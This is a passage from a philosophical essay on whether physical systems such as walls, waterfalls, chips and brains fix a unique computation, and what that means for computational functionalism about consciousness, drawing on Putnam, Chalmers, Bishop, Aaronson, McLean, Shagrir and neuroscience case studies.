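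Unlike the wall, the network must already perform the task. The result resembles Putnam's second theorem, except that the match now survives changes to the network's internal states. Chalmers's requirement that each variable have its own region seems to exclude these matches, since the translations may spread each variable over the whole network. He warned that without some such condition, a structured automaton is no harder to implement than an unstructured one. But he also suspected that his condition was too strict. Ordinary computers with virtual memory move a stored value from place to place, and a brain may well spread one quantity over many cells.

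In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the translations that their theorem guarantees. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that the contrived matches are implementations but denies that they explain much. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two answers agree. If she has learned a general method, she should still succeed when the experimenter replaces the faces with arrows. A contrived match fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect that. This gives a psychologist good reason to prefer one description over the other. It is less clear that this matters to a functionalist about experience, who needs the computation to be there whether or not it helps anyone predict anything.

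### Can unused machinery matter to experience?

Requiring the right counterfactual structure seems reasonable for deciding whether something is a word processor, but stranger for deciding whether something is in pain. A toothache is happening now, and it seems odd that its existence should depend on what the sufferer's brain would have done if she had been hearing music.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, turns this into an argument. He asks us to suppose that a robot looking at a red square has a bright red experience because it runs the right program. The square stays in place for the whole run, so the robot takes only one branch at each point where the program could branch. Bishop then imagines deleting the unused branches one at a time until only a single line of steps remains. After each deletion, the robot still goes through the same states and still reports red. If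 the unused branches are necessary for experience, the red must fade or vanish somewhere along the way, even though the only change at each stage is the loss of a branch the robot wasn't using. Bishop finds this incredible and concludes that the trimmed robot sees red too. But the trimmed robot merely goes through a line of states, so he argues that, under Putnam's mapping, a car's milometer would also see red, and so would any rock. He titled an earlier version of the argument "Dancing with Pixies", and the argument reappears in his 2026 paper with Nasuto.

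Chalmers objected that the trimmed robot no longer responds to its surroundings and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replied by imagining a camera fault that leaves the image of a red square stuck in the original robot's memory. The robot will report red whatever is in front of it, but its program is unchanged and reads the same data as before, so its experience should be unchanged too.

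The broken camera doesn't quite answer the objection, because the robot's inner branches are still intact. If the stuck image had been blue, the robot would have reported blue. Similarly, Chalmers already accepts that a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed has a mind, because her visual cortex would respond if something stimulated it. So Bishop's example shows that a mind can exist without contact with the world, which Chalmers never denied. It leaves open whether a mind can exist without its unused branches.

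Chalmers's own argument for silicon minds creates a further problem for him. He imagines a switch that replaces a circuit in a person's brain with a silicon duplicate, and supposes that flipping it changes her experience from red to blue. Her processing would stay the same, so she could never notice the change, which Chalmers considers absurd. But the robot's processing also stays the same when Bishop deletes an unused branch. Chalmers can reply that the robot has lost something relevant, since noticing depends partly on what a system would do under other conditions. He then has to explain why a loss that affects nothing that happens should dim an experience.

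Klein's *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* describes the general problem that consciousness seems to depend on a system's activity, while computation seems to depend on its structure, including structure that sits idle. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of Klein's arguments, that anaesthetics presumably remove consciousness by blocking processes that would otherwise have happened, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway.

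The anaesthesia example fits the view that only activity matters, but it can't establish it, because no one has disabled the silent neurons alone. It's hard to see how such an experiment could help, since the subject's report would come from the neurons that were still working, and she would say the same thing whether or not her experience had changed. Not everyone shares the intuition that only activity matters, either. Campero and colleagues note that integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure, counts inactive elements as part of that structure.

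Functionalists can resist Bishop's conclusion without settling the matter. On Klein's theory of implementation, computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. Idle machinery is then unnecessary, and a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. On this theory, the trimmed robot might still experience red.

However, the rock need not have experience just because the robot does. Even on a single run, the trimmed robot has parts that act on one another, as when the contents of two memory locations produce the contents of a third. A milometer goes through as many states as the robot does, but it has nothing corresponding to the memory locations. Bishop moves from robot to milometer by treating each state of the whole machine as a single label, which Chalmers's automata with parts rule out. A functionalist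 could therefore give up the unused branches and still require interacting parts. But she can no longer rely on counterfactuals alone, and she needs to explain which of a system's dispositions count as present in its activity and which belong to unused machinery.

### The cost of reading a waterfall

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a different argument against the strong claim. He applies computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory different problems need, to the work an interpreter has to do.

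His example is a waterfall. An interpreter picks a set of possible starting states for the water. If the laws of physics are reversible, each leads to a different final state. The interpreter labels each starting state with a number, and labels the final state it leads to with whatever number they want as the answer. If the starting labels stand for chess positions and the final labels for good moves, the waterfall plays chess under those labels. This is harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock, because the labels cover what the waterfall would do from every starting state in the set, not just what it did on one occasion.

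Aaronson asks how anyone would use a waterfall to play chess. A player would have to turn her chess position into a state of the water, let the water fall, and turn the result back into a move. But the only way to know which move each final state stands for is to work out the good moves, and the waterfall doesn't help with that. He conjectures that for any program that plays chess with the help of a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use one and needs about the same time and memory. He doesn't prove this, but it would be very surprising if it were false.

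Aaronson answers the charge that he is simply banning labels he dislikes by pointing out that every statement of a computational problem includes some choice of how to write down the questions and answers. Factoring would be trivial if numbers always arrived already split into their prime factors, but no one would conclude from this that factoring is easy. Computer scientists faced the same difficulty in defining the hardest of the problems that a computer can solve efficiently. They count one problem as at least as hard as another if a solver for the first, together with a translator, can solve the second. If the translator can solve the second problem unaided, every problem in the class counts as hardest, so they use a much weaker translator, such as one with very little memory. Aaronson recommends the same rule to philosophers. Under it, the claim that a waterfall computes chess is empty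 unless a translator too weak to play chess can match the waterfall's states to a chess game.

The obvious objection is that he has measured how useful the waterfall is to us. If running the right program is enough to produce feelings, it's unclear why the waterfall's feelings should depend on how much computation outsiders need to decode it. A person's toothache hurts even though nobody decodes her brain. It's fair to reply that the amount of computation a translation takes is a mathematical fact, the same for every interpreter. But that doesn't answer the objection, which is that this fact is irrelevant to whether the waterfall feels anything.

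I think that Aaronson's rule is better taken as a limit on readings than as a measure of usefulness.

Under Aaronson's rule, the matches between programs and the wall, the rock and the waterfall are not substantial, because the interpreter does the computing when she draws up the labels. The rule is weaker against Bishop's argument, because complexity theory deals with whole families of problems, such as chess from any position, while the moves of any single game fit on a short list that a player could copy out. Someone who believes that experience depends only on the run that took place can reject Aaronson's rule for the same reason they can reject Chalmers's appeal to counterfactuals.

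### The readings that pass

The strong claim is now poorly supported. Nobody has shown that a wall runs Wordstar in any sense that includes what Wordstar would do if the user pressed a different key. The surviving versions cover only automata that take no input, machines bigger than the universe, or networks that already perform the task in question. To derive conscious rocks from these versions, a critic has to hold that unused branches are irrelevant to experience and that a mind's states need no interacting parts.

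None of this rules out the multiple readings of the lamp box or the two-band gate. The readings of the box cover all sixteen settings of its switches, including those nobody chose. The switches and lamps are separate parts, and each reading gives every part its own digit. The readings also pass Aaronson's test, because changing from one to another takes only a device that flips digits or reverses their order, which is far too simple to do addition. The gate's readings pass in the same way. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, concludes more generally that theories designed to block universal implementation are still consistent with a weaker result of this kind.

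Such cases don't trouble Chalmers. The computer on his desk runs a text editor and a clock program at once, and any system that carries out a complex computation also carries out many simpler ones. But the gate is a harder case, because the editor and the clock are different activities, whereas AND and OR are rival accounts of the same voltages, and neither is a simplified version of the other.

Searle granted in his 1990 address that a tighter definition of computation, one that mentioned causal relations between states, could probably avoid the result that everything computes everything. His deeper objection was that physics contains no 0s and 1s, so somebody always has to assign them. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, separates this objection from the argument about the wall and corrects it. He argues that what a machine computes depends on an assignment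 its designers once made, not on what an observer happens to think. He compares this to money: once a central bank has decided that a certain piece of paper is money, it is an objective fact that the paper is money.

Since a brain has no designers, Preston infers that calling natural systems computers extends the word beyond its original use. Chalmers thinks no decision is necessary, because a system implements every computation whose structure matches its own causal structure. But the causal structure of the two-band gate matches AND and OR equally well, and it would do so in a brain too.

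## What could an alien scientist work out from a brain?

Ruth and Omar know many things that are not in their physical record, such as that eyes detect light and that people count things. Euan McLean asks what an investigator could learn without that kind of knowledge. His *Is the mind a program?* (2024) argues that a brain probably has no separate layer of software, and his next post introduces an alien investigator.

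McLean supposes that someone has scanned a person's brain in the finest physical detail and loaded the scan into a cluster of computer chips. The chips use the laws of physics to calculate how the brain's state would change from moment to moment. A separate program on another machine turns their stored numbers into a video of what the person is seeing. The alien understands physics, computation and consciousness completely and has perfect instruments and unlimited computing power, but it knows nothing about human beings or their machines. McLean shows the alien the chips, without the video program or the screen, and asks what experience, if any, they are producing.

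The alien finds that the charges on the transistors matter, and it writes down a string of 1s and 0s for each instant. McLean thinks even this is generous, since the alien might have studied the chips' heat or electromagnetic fields instead. It then has to work out what the digits stand for. Engineers chose how to write fractions in binary and which digit to store first, and physicists chose their units and decided to call the electron's charge negative. None of these decisions is visible in the chips, and McLean suggests the alien might conclude that they were simulating the weather or a collision of galaxies.

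His target is what he calls theoretical computational functionalism. As he defines it in *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, this is the claim that a perfect simulation of a brain, down to the atoms, would cause the same experience as the brain. He tells the argument as a story, but it can be set out in steps:

1. If the claim is true, the computation that the chips carry out fixes the experience they produce.
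2. There is a fact about which experience a system is having, and that fact depends only on the system itself, not on observers or on machines elsewhere.
3. So if the claim is true, there is also a fact, depending only on the chips, about which computation they carry out.
4. An investigator who knew everything about the chips themselves, and who had unlimited computing power, could discover any such fact.
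5. The alien knows everything about the chips themselves and has unlimited computing power, but it can't discover which computation they carry out.
6. So there is no such fact, and the claim is false.

Illusionists reject step 2, as did some commenters on McLean's post. One saw no reason beyond intuition to think consciousness is objective. Another said that if someone turns off an alarm half asleep and later forgets doing so, whether they were conscious at the time is up to interpretation. Other objections concern the alien, and people who accept step 2 can make them too.

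### Trying every encoding

Some critics doubted that the alien would fail, because it has unlimited computing power. It could read the digits in one order, then in the other, and keep whichever fits better. If neither fits, it could list every possible encoding and spend a trillion years testing each. One reply is that the alien doesn't know it is looking for a brain, so it may not recognise the right encoding when it reaches it.

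A much smaller simulation shows how far the alien could get. Suppose a chip stores one number in five binary digits at each tick of a clock, and the alien tries three encodings.

| Stored digits | Read in the usual way | Read right to left | Read with 0 and 1 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| 00001 | 1 | 16 | 30 |
| 00100 | 4 | 4 | 27 |
| 01001 | 9 | 18 | 22 |
| 10000 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
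| 11001 | 25 | 19 | 6 |

The usual encoding gives the squares of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the distance a ball falls grows with time in the same way. Reading from right to left gives a jumble that no simple law produces, so the alien can reject that encoding without having heard of balls. Swapping 0 and 1 gives another orderly sequence, whose numbers drop by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the usual encoding gives the distance the ball has fallen, the swapped one gives its height above a floor, and both describe the same fall. But if the alien takes both sequences as heights, the swapped one describes a ball dropping and the usual one describes something shooting upward ever faster, and the alien can't tell from the digits which is right.

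The case for lawful encodings gets much stronger as the simulation grows. A full quantum description of 300 particles, each with two possible states, takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the particles begin independent of one another, 600 numbers are enough to describe how they start. So under the right encoding, an astronomically long record follows from a short list and a few laws, which could hardly be a coincidence. One of McLean's critics therefore argued that the right encoding is so much simpler than the alternatives that preferring it is no longer a matter of taste. McLean wondered how the alien would find the starting list. An alien with unlimited computing power could run every short list under every short set of laws and look for a match.

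I think this rules out the weather and galaxy readings. To read a storm into the brain simulation, the alien would have to keep changing its encoding, and the storm would then be in the encoding, not the simulation, just as the word processor is in the contrived reading of Searle's wall. The remaining encodings are systematic translations of each other, like the distance the ball has fallen and its height. For example, two of them can differ only in the sign of the electron's charge. Reversing the sign of every charge in the simulated brain leaves the simulated chemistry unchanged, so the alien can't tell which sign the programmers had in mind.

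This seems unlikely to affect what anyone felt. Another critic said that one calculation might simulate several different things without producing several different experiences. McLean answered that this depends on how different the things are. If the surviving encodings included one brain thinking about the Roman Empire and another eating a sandwich, he said, the functionalist would have no answer. He is right, but he gives no example of two such brains in one lawful record, and the ball example suggests that they would be very hard to construct.

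### No way to know, or nothing to know

Other critics accepted that the alien might fail but denied that this shows there is no fact of the matter. A number with a trillion digits has definite prime factors, even though finding them might take more computing than is possible in the universe. One critic's example was a simulation run under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Anyone with the key can decrypt the result. Suppose the machine is simulating a person with a toothache, and an engineer deletes the only copy of the key. Outsiders can no longer find out about the toothache, but the machine runs exactly as before, and it would be strange if deleting the key had ended the toothache.

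McLean replied that he was asking what the alien could learn in principle, and that even infinite computing power would not be enough. This looks wrong for the encrypted machine. If the key has 100,000 binary digits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, and an alien with infinite computing power could try them all. The right key would turn a very long scrambled record into a lawful history, and the others would almost certainly leave it scrambled.

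A short message, though, can be impossible to decode, no matter how much time the alien has. Suppose it intercepts the letters XYZ and knows that the sender moved each letter of a word forward through the alphabet by an amount given in a three-letter key, where A means no places, B means one place, and so on. If the key was VYG, the word was CAT, and if the key was UKT, the word was DOG. Every other three-letter word also has a key that produces XYZ. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a cipher can hide a message perfectly only if there are at least as many keys as possible messages, as there are here. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the alien, because the three letters don't determine the word.

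If somebody sent the message, what she did before the alien saw the letters settles which word she meant, but if the wind blew three lettered tiles into a row, there is no word to recover. The alien sees the same three letters either way, so its failure to decode them doesn't reveal which happened. McLean's argument is weak here because he infers from the alien's failure that there is no fact to find, assuming that an ideal investigator could find any fact that depends only on the chips. That assumption is plausible, but the alien's ignorance of file formats doesn't support it. McLean needs to show that two encodings remain equally good after the alien has tried everything, and that they differ in some way that matters to experience.

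A functionalist who accepts step 2 can't appeal to the sender either. The programmers' intentions are facts about the programmers, not the chips, and a living brain never had a sender. If nothing in or around a brain favours Ruth's reading over Omar's, then the brain, like the tiles, has no single correct reading.

### A chip under the electrodes

If the alien examines a living brain instead of the chips, it isn't missing a manual, because none was ever written. It may also see things it couldn't see in McLean's basement, such as the eyes that send signals to the brain and the muscles that the brain moves. The brain's owner can also talk. McLean imagines two functionalists who connect rival experience detectors to the same person. The detectors rely on different readings of her brain and print different descriptions of her experience, and he says that at least one must be wrong. A critic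 suggested comparing the descriptions with what she says. That would catch a detector that printed "sandwich" when she said "Rome", but it wouldn't help us choose between Ruth and Omar, because they predict the same movements of her tongue and so the same words.

The alien would first have to find its way around the tissue, and human scientists have tried something similar with a machine they already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a chip design used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari game console as if it were an animal. Enthusiasts had already removed the casing, photographed the silicon and mapped all 3,510 transistors well enough for a simulation to run old games. The simulation gives the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, so Jonas and Kording had the kind of complete record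 that neuroscientists lack. They treated the start-up sequences of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's three behaviours.

Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain, and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 stopped one game or two. Even the transistors that only Donkey Kong needed belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so they are not specialized for that game. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors that switched on most often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, much as some visual neurons respond most to particular stimuli. They found some, but knew that the examples they presented had no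 direct role in setting the brightness.

Other methods got some things right. Jonas and Kording tested which parts of the chip influence which by checking whether one part's activity helps predict another's. This correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers in use, influence the accumulator, where results collect. When the chip ran Pitfall, though, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for reading or writing memory. They could recognise these patterns because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare them with, which an alien wouldn't have.

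The chip's designers knew what it computed, so the investigators failed to find a fact that existed. This shows that investigators can have a complete physical record and respectable statistics and still miss the computation. It doesn't show that better methods would fail. Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive, and they simulated only the start of each game. They also think a search for an adder might succeed if the investigator understood binary encoding and could control the inputs to one part of the system, but the alien doesn't know the brain's encoding.

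They judge success by how much of the designers' own description a method recovers, which includes the decision to count high voltages as 1. An alien that counted low voltages as 1 would still find that the chip's adding circuit adds, because a circuit that adds two digits and a carried digit computes the same function when 0 and 1 are swapped in all its inputs and outputs. But the alien would mix up the chip's AND and OR instructions, and no experiment on the voltages could show that it was mistaken. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij raise a different worry, that working backwards from a finished computer and from an engineered substance are incompatible methods. Anyone who starts with a brain has to decide which method applies before there is any evidence that the brain is a computer.

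### What the locust's neuron multiplies

Neuroscientists have had more success with single cells. The locust's lobula giant movement detector is a neuron that responds to objects on a collision course with the locust. Its firing rate climbs as the object approaches, peaks shortly after the object's image reaches a certain size on the eye, and then falls. The peak usually triggers the locust's escape. The neuron receives excitation that depends on the angular speed at which the image expands (ψ) and inhibition that depends on the image's angular size (θ). Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues wanted to know whether the neuron combined the two by addition or multiplication.

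They decided in favour of multiplication. As Fresco and colleagues recount, no additive combination of the two quantities fitted the recorded firing rates. Gabbiani's group also found a mechanism. The branches that collect the excitation compress it to roughly its logarithm, the cell sums the two signals, and the zone where spikes begin turns the sum into an exponential. In simplified form, the firing rate is

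*r* = e^(log ψ − αθ) = ψ × e^(−αθ),

where α measures how strongly the inhibition counts. The inhibition isn't converted to a logarithm, so the cell doesn't simply multiply ψ by θ. It multiplies ψ by a factor that shrinks as θ grows.

If an object of half-width *l* approaches at a constant speed *v*, geometry gives ψ = (2*v*/*l*) sin²(θ/2). With this arrangement, the firing rate then peaks when cot(θ/2) = α, whatever the object's speed or width. If α is 4.7, the peak comes when the object spans about 24 degrees, whether it is small and close or large and further off. If the cell instead subtracted a multiple of θ from ψ, the angle at the peak would vary with speed and size. The two hypotheses therefore predict different firing rates, and an experimenter with a computer screen and an electrode can choose between them, though doing so took Gabbiani's group more than twenty years. Fresco and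 colleagues call this a case of underdetermination, where the data in hand fit more than one hypothesis and new data can separate them.

Ruth and Omar's disagreement returns where the two signals merge and their voltages sum. That stretch of the cell adds if the voltages stand for log ψ and −αθ, and multiplies if they stand for ψ and e^(−αθ). Both descriptions use the same voltages, so no recording could provide evidence for one over the other, and Fresco and colleagues count this as indeterminacy. They speculate that the locust also uses the sum as plain addition, perhaps when responding to objects that are moving away. If so, addition would be useful to the locust, but that wouldn't make the description of the cell as multiplying wrong.

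Relabelling can also change what the whole cell appears to compute. Suppose an investigator lets each firing rate stand for its own logarithm. The output is then log ψ − αθ, and the cell is subtracting. Gabbiani's group established a relation between physical quantities, namely how spikes per second depend on degrees and degrees per second. This rules out any reading that, with its labels held fixed, predicts the wrong number of spikes. But a reading that changes its labels and its rule together always predicts the right number, so recording with more electrodes wouldn't rule it out.

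### Light in the hearing areas

An alien probably couldn't work out what a piece of cortex is for from its location alone. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur published an experiment on ferrets. When the animals were newborn, researchers had rerouted nerve fibres from the eye into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ears to the hearing areas of the cortex. As the animals grew up, cells in those areas came to respond to light much as visual cells do, and together they formed a map of the retina.

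According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), the researchers rewired only one side of the brain so that they could train the ferrets using the intact side. The ferrets learned to go left for a light shown to that side and right for a sound. Then the researchers showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. If the light had seemed like a sound to the ferrets, they should have gone right, but they went left. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart using the rewired pathway, though it needed coarser stripes than the normal visual pathway does.

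Many researchers had expected the opposite. According to Georgia State University's account of Pallas's work, they thought each sensory area had a fixed label, so activity in the auditory cortex would always produce a sensation of sound. That idea fits the flashes people see when they press gently on a closed eyelid, although no light has entered the eye. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë ask why activity in one area of cortex should go with visual experience rather than auditory. The ferret results suggest that the answer depends partly on where the area's input comes from.

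The experiment rules out the simplest reading by location, on which activity in the auditory cortex always concerns sound. Mind Hacks concludes that the animals experience the light as visual. That is a natural interpretation, but going left shows only that a ferret grouped the new light with other lights. It could have done so because all the lights had a position and edges, regardless of how it experienced them. Nobody knows how far the result extends to adults, either. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, point out that cortex is most likely to take on a new role in the earliest stages of development, before an area's distinctive features have fully formed.

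The new input altered the tissue, which is the most important limitation for the alien. The rewired cortex developed a map of the retina, and later work in Pallas's laboratory found that its remaining hearing function was impaired. So the ferret experiments can't show whether connections to the outside matter when the tissue stays exactly the same.

### One component in two systems

The philosopher Martin Davies imagined such a case in 1991. A component in one creature's visual system takes in the small differences between the two eyes' images and gives out depth. A physically identical component in another creature's auditory system gives out some property of sounds. Philosophers call the first the visex and the second the audex. If an engineer swapped them, both creatures would carry on as before.

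An alien that received the component in a jar could learn how it responds to every possible input, but not whether its states concern depth or sound, because that depends on what the component is connected to. If the alien found the component in place, it could trace the fibres back to the eyes or the ears. Philosophers dispute whether these connections also change what the component computes. Egan's *In defense of narrow mindedness* lists Davies among the externalists, who think that physically identical subjects might differ psychologically. On Egan's own account, the visex and the audex compute the same mathematical function, which two creatures put to different uses.

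Shagrir (2001), in *Content, computation and externalism*, thought the existing arguments against views like Egan's were unconvincing but repairable, and he rebuilt Davies's argument as part of the repair. He concluded that computational theories of the mind must mention what states represent. He added that this makes a computation depend on the outside world only if the content of a psychological state does too, which he left open.

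His three-band gate, which computes AND or OR depending on how an investigator groups the middling voltages, shows how a component's connections could affect which function it computes. Suppose the component is that gate. The cells that receive its output respond to a middling voltage as if it were low in the visual system, and as if it were high in the auditory system. The gate then serves as an AND gate in vision and an OR gate in hearing, and an alien who examined it in isolation would have no reason to prefer either reading. Richmond, in *Computational Externalism*, argues from research on colour vision that a brain's environment even affects which features of its causal structure count as computational. Whether such connections ever rule out all readings but one is a further question.

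McLean deliberately took away the video program and the screen and put the chips in a jar, because he thinks an experience must depend only on the system that has it. A functionalist can object that he drew the system's boundary too tightly, and that in a living creature it should include the eyes and muscles, perhaps even the surroundings. That objection is harder to defend for a woman dreaming of the sea in a dark room. If a surgeon cut the fibres from her eyes without waking her, the activity in her cortex might go on as before, and it is hard to believe that her dream would change at that moment. An externalist could answer that what matters is where the fibres used to lead, but an alien who arrived after the operation couldn't find that out from her cortex.

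## What might single out one computation as the brain's own?

If one reading of a brain is correct, some fact must make it correct. Philosophers have looked for that fact in how a system's parts respond to one another, in what its states represent, in the history that shaped it, in the simplicity of the reading, and in the system's own dynamics. We can test each proposal on the lamp box and the three-band gate. What the box computes depends on how its states are labeled. It adds if up and lit count as 1, and computes *x* + *y* + 1 if down and dark do. What the gate computes depends on how its voltages are grouped. It computes AND if only high voltages count as 1, and OR if middling voltages do too. A brain has far more structure than either device and may allow fewer readings. But if a proposal fails on the box or the gate for a reason that doesn't depend on the device's simplicity, it will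 fail on a brain too.

### What the other parts respond to

On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a system's working parts determine what it computes. A computer, he says, consists of components that process digits according to a rule, and a digit is a class of physical states that the components respond to in the same way. A commercial logic gate gives the same output whether it receives 0.3 or 0.6 volts, so both voltages count as the same digit. An investigator can find this out by experiment without considering what the digit stands for.

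The three-band gate has three digits by the same test. When both inputs are low, the output is low, but raising one input to a middling voltage makes the output middling. So the gate responds differently to middling and low voltages, and a similar check shows that it also responds differently to middling and high ones. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, concludes that the gate's computation is the full table with three digits. The AND and OR readings each leave out a difference that changes the output, and Dewhurst thinks they depend on what people use the gate for.

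Piccinini gives more weight to the gate's surroundings, such as whether the next component treats middling voltages as low or as high, but he looks only as far as a creature's sense receptors and muscle fibres. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, argue that this is sometimes not far enough. They imagine a three-band gate that controls a robotic arm. A low output moves the arm by less than 45 degrees, a middling output by 45 to 90, and a high output by more than 90. An observer who records every voltage and movement still can't tell whether a middling movement counts as moving, so she can't tell whether the gate computes AND or OR.

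Piccinini replies that a system usually performs its maximal task, the one that uses every distinction it can make, which here is the function with three digits. Fresco and colleagues doubt that this holds in general, because engineers give a processor's arithmetic unit more inputs than many of its tasks need, and evolution doesn't guarantee economical designs either. The rule also can't single out one reading of the lamp box, since all three readings use every switch setting and lamp pattern.

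### What the relabellings have in common

On Piccinini's view, the box carries out one computation, the pattern that all its readings share, so there is no need to choose between them. In a passage that Fresco and colleagues quote, he calls relabelling "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" that leaves a system's workings and abilities unchanged.

The four settings of a pair of switches can be called *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in the order that the usual reading numbers them 0 to 3. Setting both pairs to *b* lights the same lamps as setting one to *a* and the other to *c*. On the usual reading, this means that 1 + 1 = 0 + 2. If down and dark count as 1, it means that 2 and 2 give the same result as 3 and 1, namely 5. If the switches and lamps are read from right to left, it means that 2 and 2 give the same result as 0 and 1. These are three ways of writing one fact about the box, and every other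 fact in its table translates in the same way. Ruth's addition and Omar's multiplication also translate into each other, so their quarrel would be like one between people who measure a room in feet and in metres.

A functionalist about consciousness can welcome this, since she can say that experience depends on the pattern and not on whether anyone calls it addition. This reply is less useful against regrouping, because relabelling can't turn the two readings of Shagrir's XOR/OR gate into each other, so they don't share a pattern that could replace them both. Dewhurst responds by keeping the finest pattern, with all three voltage bands.

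That answer implies that two adding machines carry out different computations if one uses three-band gates and the other uses ordinary two-band gates, even though people use both for the same sums. Dewhurst accepts this and distinguishes the computation from the algorithm that people use the machine to follow.

A harder problem concerns two gates, one that gives a high output only when both inputs are high and one that gives a high output when at least one is. Exchanging "high" and "low" turns one gate's input-output table into the other's, so the two have the same pattern, yet an engineer could not swap them in a working computer. Dewhurst grants that there is perhaps no computational difference between them in isolation, but adds that anyone could tell them apart in the same machine because they would respond differently to the same voltages.

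If particular voltages matter, though, it's unclear why small differences in voltage shouldn't matter too. Dewhurst admits that his argument might imply that no two physical systems ever compute the same thing. He suggests that experts in a field could decide which physical properties are relevant, or that one might simply accept the result. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, think he concedes too much. By his reasoning, a gate whose low band starts at 0.11 volts would compute something different from one whose low band starts at 0.1. They count two systems as equivalent if they have the same number of digits, the same number of processing units and the same relations between input and output digits, so an AND gate made of water pipes can match an electrical one. A functionalist needs something like this too, since silicon and neurons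 don't share their voltages. But Fresco and Miłkowski's test still leaves open whether a gate computes AND or OR.

The reply also needs a rule about which relabellings count. If a single swap must apply to the whole machine, both kinds of gate in a circuit still differ from each other afterwards. If an investigator may swap the labels on each wire separately, much less survives, because eight of the sixteen possible two-input gates, including AND, OR and their opposites, then have the same pattern. So "the structure that all the readings share" is well defined only once somebody has specified which readings to include.

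The philosopher André Curtis-Trudel accepts that a system's computational identity is relative to a labelling scheme, but argues that this does no harm to science. Once the scheme is fixed, the system has exactly one computational identity, and explanations can proceed from there. That may be enough to explain how an animal reaches for food, but a functionalist about experience would still want to know which scheme determines whether someone has a toothache.

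### What the states represent

A device's internal physics equally supports every structure the device carries out, so something else must determine which one counts when scientists classify what it computes. Shagrir argues that the deciding factor is content, meaning what the device's states represent.

In the three-band gate, suppose that low and middling outputs both represent apples and high outputs represent oranges. Low and middling outputs are then grouped together, and the gate computes AND. If middling outputs represent oranges instead, it computes OR. If the outputs came to represent pears and plums, with the line between them in the same place, the gate would still compute the same function, because on Shagrir's view the computation depends on which states share a content. Sometimes inputs and outputs aren't enough to decide, and he then looks at whether an internal state carries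 one content throughout or two contents in two of its sub-states.

The philosopher Mark Sprevak uses "the received view" to mean the idea that computation requires representation. He argues that this view explains why a machine that uses marbles and one that uses electrical signals can do the same calculation, since their inputs and outputs can stand for the same numbers. It also explains two conflicting intuitions about a pair of machines with identical insides, one that plays chess and one that predicts share prices. They seem to compute different functions because their states are about different things, but they also seem to compute the same function because someone could interpret both as working on the same numbers. In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst keeps only the second intuition and holds that the two machines carry out one computation that people put to two uses.

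Content can single out one computation only if something determines what the states represent, and a simple correlation between a state and the world may not be enough. Suppose the lamp box is in a hall with seven seats and two doors, and each door admits at most three people. Sensors set each pair of switches to show, in ordinary binary, how many people have come through one door. If the switches represent arrivals and the lamps represent occupied seats, the box adds. But each pair of switches corresponds just as reliably to the number of people its door can still admit, and the lamps to the number of empty seats. If the states represent those quantities, the box computes *x* + *y* + 1, because the hall has one more seat than the doors can fill. If a state represented everything it reliably varied with, it would represent both quantities, and content wouldn't determine which of the two functions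 the box computes.

A deeper worry is that the account may be circular. Many philosophers hope to explain what a mental state represents by what the brain computes. Piccinini objects that if what the brain computes depends on what its states represent, this explanation assumes what it was meant to explain. Shagrir replies that only a theory that takes content for granted is circular. A computational theory can still explain the mind in non-mental terms, as long as it also explains content in non-mental terms. He adds that appealing to computation never gave philosophers that explanation of content by itself. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the content account incomplete. A functionalist who adopts it must also explain how brain states get their content, and she can't say that they get it from being conscious, since consciousness is what she hopes to explain by computation.

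### A coin machine in Panama

Dewhurst objects that nothing inside a machine gives its states content, so an observer has to supply it. He adapts an example from Daniel Dennett. An American vending machine enters a certain internal state whenever somebody inserts a quarter. It enters the same state for a Panamanian quarter-balboa, which has the same size, shape and weight. In the United States, the state stands for a quarter, and accepting a quarter-balboa is an error. If the owner ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, the same state stands for a quarter-balboa and accepting a quarter becomes the error, although nobody has altered the mechanism.

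The example shows that content can depend on facts outside the machine, but not that it depends on an observer. The facts Dewhurst lists include which country the machine is in and which coin it usually accepts, and a visitor who was mistaken about either would be wrong about the machine. The owner's purposes do matter, as they do for any artefact, and a brain has no owner. But biologists often say what an organ is for without mentioning anyone's purposes. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts, so pumping is what philosophers call its teleological function.

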